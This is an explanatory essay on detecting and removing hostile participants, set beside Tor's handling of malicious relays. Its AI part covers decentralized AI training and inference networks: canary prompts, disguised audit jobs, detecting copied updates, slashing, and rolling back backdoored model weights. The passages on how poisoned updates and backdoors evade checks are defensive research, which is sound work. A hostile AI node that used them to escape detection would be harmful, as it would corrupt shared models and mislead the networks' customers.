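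In December 2021 a critic asked which large hostile groups the Tor Project had found on its own. Koppen (2021), who posts on the project's blog as gk, replied in *Recent rejection of relays* that the project's own scanners and investigations had found 680 of the 681 attacking relays on a published list. He also admitted that relying so heavily on outsiders in earlier years had been a mistake. The list contained only relays that someone had found attacking users, so KAX17 wouldn't have appeared on it however good the scanners were.

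### Taking away the reward for tampering

If a browser refuses unencrypted pages, an exit can't downgrade the connection as the 2020 attacker did. In the August 2020 thread, one participant proposed moving Tor Browser in stages towards HTTPS only, assuming that a rogue exit gains much less when its operator can't see or change the content. Georg Koppen thought the assumption reasonable. Tor Browser 11.5 made HTTPS-only mode the default in 2022, and Koppen expected it to greatly reduce the incentive to set up exits for tampering.

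The argument is sound for web pages, but operators can still gain something from other traffic. On the morning of 2 October 2026, 333 of Tor's roughly 3,000 exits began redirecting SSH connections to 12 servers belonging to an attacker. According to KABA's *How I got over 300 Tor exit nodes removed* (2026), the exits also blocked certain ports so that e-mail would pass through them unencrypted. They forwarded encrypted web traffic as usual.

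These relays belonged to honest operators. In August, the attacker broke into their servers, installed a program that steals passwords, and waited two months. The attacker also turned some of the relays into exits by changing their settings. Waiting periods and good records offer no protection here, because the honest operators had already waited and built good records.

KABA noticed the attack that Friday morning when SSH software, which remembers each server's key, warned that a familiar server's key had changed. The attacker stole passwords from users who ignored the warning (The Hacker News, *Attackers Hijacked Over 300 Tor Exit Relays to Intercept SSH Connections*, 2026). KABA told the Tor Project that evening. Cimpanu's *Hacker hijacks 10% of Tor exit nodes* (2026) reports that the campaign went undetected for three days, but that is closer to how long it took to stop it.

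To find the other hijacked exits, KABA wrote a small exitmap module that connected through each exit from one of KABA's servers to another. The first server checked the key it received, as Winter and Lindskog's SSH module does. The second checked whether the connection came from the chosen exit. About a dozen exits presented a false key. More than 300 passed the connection through the attacker's servers without changing anything, so a test of the keys alone would have missed about 96% of the hijacked relays.

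Tor users' own software raised the first alarm. AI networks mostly lack this advantage, because a doctored answer looks like ordinary text to the person who receives it. If customers' software occasionally checked an answer's fingerprint and reported failures, any customer could be a tester, and an attacker couldn't tell which ones were.

AI networks can also reduce the rewards for hostile operators. A node that receives only public prompts gains nothing by copying them. A customer who installs software only from an approved list loses little if a hostile node puts the name of a malicious package into an answer.

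### Disguised test jobs for AI nodes

Random audits of inference can miss rare attacks, as exitmap can. If a node alters one answer in 1,000 and the network audits 5% of 10,000 answers, the chance that an audit hits an altered one is about 39%. Test jobs can do better if the network can guess what the attacker wants. For instance, a request for code to process a cryptocurrency payment is more likely to provoke tampering than a request for a poem.

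Tor's experience suggests that the network should hide such jobs by sending them through ordinary customer accounts, at ordinary times, and making them read like part of a real conversation. If they all come from the coordinator's own address, operators can recognise them as easily as they could recognise exitmap without its extra relay. Each node also needs different prompts, because colluding operators can compare what they received. The network then has to compute a separate correct answer for each prompt, which limits how many prompts it can send.

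Researchers have already audited intermediaries from the outside, in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 tests of unofficial model resellers and the *API-TAIL* audits. Both looked for substituted models, so they don't show how many intermediaries insert malicious content. A test based on the style of the whole text would probably miss a single line inserted into an otherwise genuine answer.

A reseller also makes it hard to assign blame, the same problem Winter and Lindskog had with internet providers. A bad answer may come from the reseller, the node behind it or something in between. KABA's method of checking the connection from both ends could help if the network controls a node at the far end.

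### Passwords planted in prompts

A network can hide a unique password, often called a canary, in a realistic prompt. The prompt might ask for help with a program that can't connect to a database, and include the address and password of a decoy database. If anyone logs in, the network looks up which node received that password.

HoneyConnector's results suggest how many canaries this would take. The operators it caught tried about 60% of the passwords they received on average, but one relay in Britain received 31 and someone tried only three. At that lower rate, sending a spying node 20 canaries would give an 87% chance of catching it. A network of 1,000 nodes would therefore need about 20,000 canaries, which is few for one that answers millions of prompts.

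The network has to send the canary to exactly one node. If other nodes check the answer, any of them could have leaked the password, so the network should exempt these prompts from duplicate checking without letting the nodes notice. If the model is split among several nodes, the operators of different stages may each recover the password from the activations, so the network can trace a leak only to the group.

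A login proves that the password leaked, but someone other than the operator may have stolen it by breaking into the node, as happened with the Tor relays in October 2026. The difference matters little to customers, so the network should stop sending prompts to the node either way. But the login alone isn't enough evidence to accuse the operator of spying.

### Copied updates and nodes that fail together

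In training, an operator with several identities may submit nearly the same work under each name. A common measure of how alike two updates are is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction, as an update and its exact copy do, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the operator adds random noise half as large as the update to a copy, the score drops to about 0.89, and noise as large as the update lowers it to about 0.71. The noise also makes the update less useful, which lowers the node's rating. Honest updates resemble one another too, because they all improve the same model. A network would have to measure how similar they are by training on different texts with its own nodes.

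Live training runs have used Gauntlet's comparison of assigned and random text, which also catches nodes that copy a stranger's work. But neither method can link two nodes if their owner does the full work on both, as saboteurs are willing to do. Nodes that carry pieces of the same backdoor might still share an unusual component in their updates, but this is speculative, and updates from an honest team with its own training recipe could share one too.

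Checking when nodes arrive requires no access to their work. Pluralis-8B had 669 arrivals in 40 days, or about 0.7 an hour. If the arrivals had been independent, five or more in one hour would have happened about once every 54 days, so any such hour would have been worth investigating. But real arrivals aren't independent, because one popular post can bring in many nodes at once. The 1.8 million fake graphics processors at io.net would have stood out on a chart of arrivals, but an operator who added one node a day would look like normal growth.

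Inference nodes that secretly forward their prompts to the same commercial service will all stop answering when that service breaks down. Nodes that share a cloud company or a time zone also go offline together, so a shared outage doesn't prove forwarding, but it is a reason to send test jobs to the whole group.

Sybilhunter could search nine years of history because Tor publishes an archive of its relay lists. An AI network can likewise archive and publish arrivals, departures, hardware types, hosting companies and scores, without revealing anyone's home address. Keeping the archive costs very little, and someone may later use it to recognise an attack that the organisers took for a bug.

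### How many suspects are innocent

Suppose 20 of a network's 1,000 nodes are hostile, and a test catches 95% of hostile nodes but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will flag 19 hostile nodes and about 10 of the 980 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged nodes are honest.

| Hostile nodes among 1,000 | Hostile nodes flagged | Honest nodes flagged | Share of suspects that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
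| 200 | 190 | 8 | 96% |
| 20 | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 16% |

The middle row is fairly realistic. HoneyConnector caught 27 sniffing exits when Tor had up to about 1,000 exits online at a time. Over the whole period, it sent decoys through 2,611 relay identities, some of which were probably the same relays after a software update. It therefore caught between 1% and 3% of exits sniffing.

Repeating the test every week flags more honest operators. After ten weeks, a 1% error rate will have flagged about 94 of the 980 honest nodes at least once. Running a second test only on the nodes that the first one flagged works much better. With the same error rates, both tests together flag about 18 hostile nodes and, nine times out of ten, no honest one. This holds only if the two tests make mistakes for different reasons. A faulty graphics card that fails one computation check will probably fail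 the next, so the second test should use another method.

The same arithmetic makes canaries valuable, even though they catch only spies who use what they steal. An outsider has almost no chance of guessing a long random password, so false alarms are rare and one login is enough to act on. A match in uptime or settings is much weaker evidence, and Sybilhunter's alerts were meant only to show a person where to look.

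Weak signs become more useful when several point to the same group. Suppose ten nodes arrive in the same hour and three of them fail a test with a 1% error rate. The chance of three failures among ten unrelated honest nodes is about one in 9,000. But ten machines that belong to one honest operator may share a faulty driver and fail together. If that operator has declared them as a family, whoever runs the checks can ask about the driver before treating the nodes as hostile. KAX17's relays had no declared family and no contact address, so nobody could ask their operator about them.

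## Removing nodes and undoing the damage

Some suspected nodes belong to honest operators who configured them badly. For weeks, and perhaps months, at least a third of the Tor exits run by the non-profit Unredacted could not look up website names, so users routed through them could open almost no sites. According to Unredacted's *How we accidentally broke our Tor exit relays*, the Tor Project told the group about the fault and how to reproduce it. Unredacted switched off one networking feature, and its exits were soon running at full capacity.

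### How Tor removes a relay

Tor's procedure leaves room for cases like this one:

1. Someone e-mails a private list. The Tor Project asks for the relay's address or fingerprint (a code that identifies it), a description of what it did, and anything else needed to reproduce the fault.
2. The Network Health team, the staff who look after the relays, try to reproduce it.
3. If the fault could be an honest mistake, they contact the operator and try to fix it together. The Tor Project skips this step when a relay clearly attacks users, for example by recording their traffic.
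4. If the operator doesn't answer or doesn't fix the fault, the team adds a rule against the relay to a private set of files that it shares with the directory authorities.
5. Each authority decides for itself whether to apply the rule, as Goulet (2019), in *State of Bad Relay Team*, explains. The relay leaves the network once a majority have applied it.

The staff can't remove a relay on their own, which gk describes as deliberate. According to the Tor Project's *How to deal with bad relays*, seven of the nine authorities normally apply the team's rules, and the other two apply none. A removal therefore needs five of the seven and stalls if three are slow.

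Besides rejecting a relay, which removes it from the list, the authorities can restrict what it does. The BadExit flag stops users' software from choosing a relay as an exit but leaves it available for other positions. The MiddleOnly flag, which a Tor Project design proposal describes, also stops it from serving as a guard or doing the directory work that the 2014 attackers used to learn which hidden services people were looking up.

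The Tor Project once gave the BadExit flag to relays that tampered with traffic, because it thought they could still be useful as middle relays. Koppen (2020), in *Guidelines and processes for our bad relay work*, reports that a number of them were also misbehaving in subtler ways, so the project now rejects such relays outright. AI networks could follow the same rule. If a node has sold answers from a cheap model, its operator shouldn't be allowed to train the shared model or score other nodes' work.

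### Why Tor avoids automatic removal

Tor's scanners alert staff but don't remove relays themselves. The Tor Project worries that automatic removal could cause unintended censorship, and points out that many faulty relays are just misconfigured. Its plan for fighting malicious relays also mentions attackers who knocked honest guards offline, which forced users to pick new guards that might be hostile. If software removed every relay that looked faulty, an attacker could get the same result by making honest relays look faulty.

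To keep their unpublished tests secret, the staff also withhold many of their reasons for removing relays, which hurts honest operators. In November 2021 the authorities removed about 600 relays at once, most of them middle relays. Koppen wrote that there was no evidence of an attack, but that relays in the middle position could carry one out. When someone asked what the relays had done, Koppen declined to give details. The timing suggests that many of them belonged to KAX17. If so, the removal was probably right, but an innocent operator in the group would have received the same answer.

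In November 2025, a volunteer called forest described a smaller case in *Exact criteria for receiving a BadExit flag*. Forest had helped another operator set up an exit at the same hosting company and with the same settings as forest's own. The new exit received the BadExit flag within days, but forest's did not. Koppen explained that BadExit can mean a technical fault or accompany the MiddleOnly flag, and the new relay turned out to have both flags. The public thread ends with forest asking why the relay was unsuitable as an exit.

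A network can keep its tests secret and still announce each removal. In the mailing-list thread *'How to report bad relays' (blog entry)*, a participant complained that outsiders couldn't tell whether the authorities had removed a relay or its operator had switched it off. By 2021, according to Koppen, the Tor Project published its general criteria and the fingerprints of relays it had rejected for attacks. AI networks could publish the date and type of every ban without revealing which prompt caught the node.

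### Appeals

The error message that a rejected relay receives contains the address for appeals. In *Relays marked as rejected*, an operator called Loooo used it after the authorities rejected six new relays because of missing family settings. Koppen lifted the block once Loooo had corrected the settings. Lifting a block takes effect within a few hours, when a majority of the authorities have picked up the change. This case seems to conflict with nusenu's statement that the authorities never acted against relays over family settings.

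Appeals by e-mail can also get lost. In January 2025, petition_tricky750 was waiting for an answer about five relays, but Koppen had received no e-mail (*All of my nodes have been banned*).

For AI networks, appeals to a newly drawn group of verifiers, as in VeriLLM, would settle disputes about a computation faster than an e-mail list. The verifiers need evidence, so the network has to keep the disputed answer, its fingerprint, the validator's own numbers and the type of GPU each side used. Without these records, someone who lost a deposit to a rounding error could not prove it.

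### Slashing and bans in AI networks

An AI network's software can exclude a node within seconds. In INTELLECT-2, the servers that distribute new weights accept connections only from nodes on a current list, so Prime Intellect can cut off a misbehaving node by changing a firewall rule. SENTINEL bans a node after five violations.

Some designs also automate the fines. In *PolyLink* (2025), an inference network, validators score each node's work, and if a validator's score is too far from the median, a program on a blockchain takes part of that validator's deposit. This punishes a validator who inflates a friend's score, but it can also punish the only validator who checked the work. Suppose four validators give a node 0.9 without checking anything, and a fifth reruns the model, finds that the node used a different model, and gives 0.2. The median is 0.9, so the fifth loses money. *PolyLink*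 assumes that fewer than a third of validators are malicious, but lazy validators can cause this even if none are malicious.

Prime Intellect took a precaution against penalizing honest operators whose workers download damaged weights. Rollouts made with those weights would fail the checks, so each worker computes a hash of the weights it has downloaded and compares it with the hash from the training nodes. If they differ, the worker throws the file away and waits for the next version.

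Pausing a node should require less evidence than taking its deposit. A pause does little harm if the network has spare nodes. Lidin and colleagues kept slightly more participants in Covenant-72B than each merge needed, so that others could replace any that dropped out. Leaving a suspected node in place can do much more harm, since a one-day review would let its updates into about 68 rounds. The network should therefore pause the node as soon as it fails a check, and freeze its deposit while a second validator repeats the check.

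Even a pause can hurt an honest operator. Freezing a $1,000 deposit for two weeks costs about $2 in interest, but an operator who kept renting a Covenant-72B node during the pause would pay about $16,800. The review has to finish within a day or two, so someone must be available to do it.

### When a group fails a check

If several nodes each run some of a model's layers, a bad result may not show which of them was at fault. Rejecting the result protects the customer immediately, but fining the whole group would be a mistake because it would punish honest nodes too. If 10% of nodes are hostile and cheat on every job, an honest node in random groups of four would be fined on about 27% of its jobs (1 − 0.9³), whenever at least one of the other three nodes was hostile.

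SYNTHETIC-2's stage-by-stage replay avoids this problem. A network that lacks the resources for the replay can reject the results without fining any node, then regroup the nodes. After ten jobs, a node that always cheats has ten failures, while an honest one has two or three on average. The chance that an honest node fails all ten is about one in 470,000. A node that cheats on one job in ten would be much harder to find this way, so the network would have to replay some jobs to catch it.

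### Rolling back a training run

Removing a Tor relay protects every later connection, but a poisoned update stays in a model's weights after its sender has left. The most reliable repair is a *rollback*, in which the organisers return to weights saved before the bad update and resume training from there.

Suppose a hostile update is merged in round 2,000 of a 3,000-round run and someone discovers it in round 2,400. The organisers restore the weights from just before round 2,000 and redo 400 rounds, about 13% of the planned training. At Covenant-72B's pace and Cruz's prices, redoing them would take about six days and cost roughly $170,000.

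Rollback needs saved checkpoints. At 2 bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a 72-billion-parameter model takes 144 GB. Saving one every 100 rounds would give 30 checkpoints totaling 4.3 TB, and storing them would cost very little compared with the training. The nearest clean checkpoint would on average be about 50 rounds older than necessary, so the network would have to redo about 50 extra rounds. INTELLECT-2's distribution servers keep only the last five versions, because rollouts from older weights are of no use. Undoing an attack 400 rounds old would therefore require a separate archive.

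In Covenant-72B, each node sends only the largest parts of its update and saves the rest to add to its next one. After a rollback, every node should also delete those saved parts, because they come from training on poisoned weights.

### Why subtracting the update is not enough

The organisers can subtract the hostile node's share and keep the other 400 rounds if they act at once. In the earlier three-node example, a weight moved from 0.50 to 0.77 after the hostile node submitted a made-up pseudo-gradient of −0.90. A third of that pseudo-gradient added 0.30 to the weight, so subtracting 0.30 gives 0.47, the value the two honest updates would have produced together.

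Suppose honest nodes keep training and pull the weight back from 0.77 to 0.50 before anyone notices the bad update. Subtracting 0.30 then gives 0.20, which is much worse than doing nothing. The honest nodes have already responded to the bad update, and nobody can separate that response from their ordinary learning without redoing the training.

In the table, the hostile operator has been contributing since round 300:

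| Repair in round 2,400 | Rounds to redo | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with clean text | 0 | The backdoor |
| Subtract the hostile share | 0 | Its effect on 400 rounds of honest updates, and possibly an overcorrection |
| Return to round 2,000 | 400 (13%) | Earlier bad updates from the same operator |
| Return to round 300 | 2,100 (70%) | Bad updates from nodes that nobody has linked to the operator |

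Continuing to train on clean text takes the least compute, but it may not remove a backdoor. One that a single middle node planted in a split model survived extra safety training.

### Records of who contributed what

To choose between round 2,000 and round 300, the organisers have to know which updates came from the hostile operator and which of those were bad. INTELLECT-2 keeps a shared ledger of workers' contributions, and each contributor has a cryptographic signing key. A training network could have each node sign a hash of its update and the validator sign the list of updates it merged, so that nodes could not later deny sending an update and validators could not deny merging it.

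The updates themselves also have to be kept. In Covenant-72B, each participant posted them to its own storage account, so a suspected participant would control the evidence against it. A compressed update takes about 2 GB, so keeping every merged update from the last 400 rounds would need about 13 TB.

To recompute an old update, a checker needs the signed file, the starting weights, the assigned text, and the memory that the node carried over from earlier rounds. Covenant's nodes kept that memory on their own machines. If the organisers know the backdoor's trigger, they can instead try it on the saved checkpoints. Five tests are enough to find where the backdoor appeared among 30 checkpoints, provided that it persisted in later ones. Without the trigger, the cautious choice is to go back to the operator's first contribution.

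Finding attacks sooner reduces the work needed to recover from them. If a node sends a bad update every round and the network recomputes a random 0.25% of merged updates, it will check one of that node's updates about once every 400 rounds. At 2%, it will do so about once every 50 rounds, and the rollback falls from 13% of the run to under 2%. The extra checking takes about 1.75% of the computation in every run, so on these numbers it saves more computation than it uses if more than about 15% of runs are attacked. A node that sends only one bad update would usually escape checking at either rate.

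### Who can remove the remover

Whoever bans nodes, picks the checkpoint and signs the merge list can do more damage than any node. In Tor, the directory authorities hold this power. The Tor Project's *Directory authority expectations* sets out the limits on them. The group of about ten chooses its own members, and only a small minority may work for the Tor Project or sit on its board. If the community loses trust in the authorities, developers or users can replace them, because users' software determines whose list is accepted.

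The separation is weaker in practice because the authorities rely on the Network Health team's recommendations. But two authorities apply no rules, which shows that an authority can refuse, and the others could do the same if a recommendation looked wrong.

In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect ran the training nodes and the validators, and could ban anyone. Bittensor divides control among more parties. According to Lui and Sun, whoever creates a subnet defines the work its miners do and how validators score it. Three people jointly hold the keys for upgrading the whole network, and token holders influence how much each subnet earns.

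### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

Covenant AI ran three Bittensor subnets, for pre-training, computing power and reinforcement learning, until it left the network on 9 April 2026. The Block reported that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of cutting off payments, retiring infrastructure, taking away Covenant's power to moderate its own channels, and timing large token sales to put pressure on it. Dare also claimed that Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that approves upgrades.

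Steeves answered the four accusations the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he couldn't suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all of their rewards, and that his sales had changed the payments as anyone's would. He said the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said that he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting critical posts, and that he didn't know what the claim about infrastructure meant. He did not respond to the claim about control over upgrades.

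Dare's conduct also drew criticism. *The Bittensor Schism*, an article on the Bittensor community news site TAO Daily, reports that Dare sold subnet tokens worth about $10 million within hours of the announcement. Bittensor's currency fell 15% that evening, and many backers of Covenant's subnets lost money.

In both accounts, Steeves sold tokens and the sales affected the payments to Covenant. So even in Steeves's version, a large token holder can cut a training project's income without banning anyone or breaking a rule. Tor has no equivalent, because its authorities hold no tokens and pay nobody.

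Steeves then proposed letting token holders vote on who owns a subnet. Under the plan in TAO Daily's *Bittensor community presses Const on the conviction upgrade* ("Const" is Steeves's nickname), a vote's weight would depend on how many tokens a holder locks up and for how long. Covenant's three subnets would go first, so that the community could take them back. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* describes a further plan to move the network's governance onto the blockchain in summer 2026 and dissolve the foundation behind Bittensor.

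Voting would make it harder for one person to act alone, but only if no one holds most of the tokens. A few accounts dominated most of the subnets that Lui and Sun studied. Steeves was a top holder in the pre-training subnet and said he would lock his tokens. By June that subnet had moved on to the Teutonic contest.

Covenant's published weights carry an open licence, so its participants, or anyone else with enough hardware, could continue training them elsewhere, much as Tor's users can switch to other authorities. But a new group would also have to find money for the hardware, and Covenant's funding had come from Bittensor, the network it was leaving.
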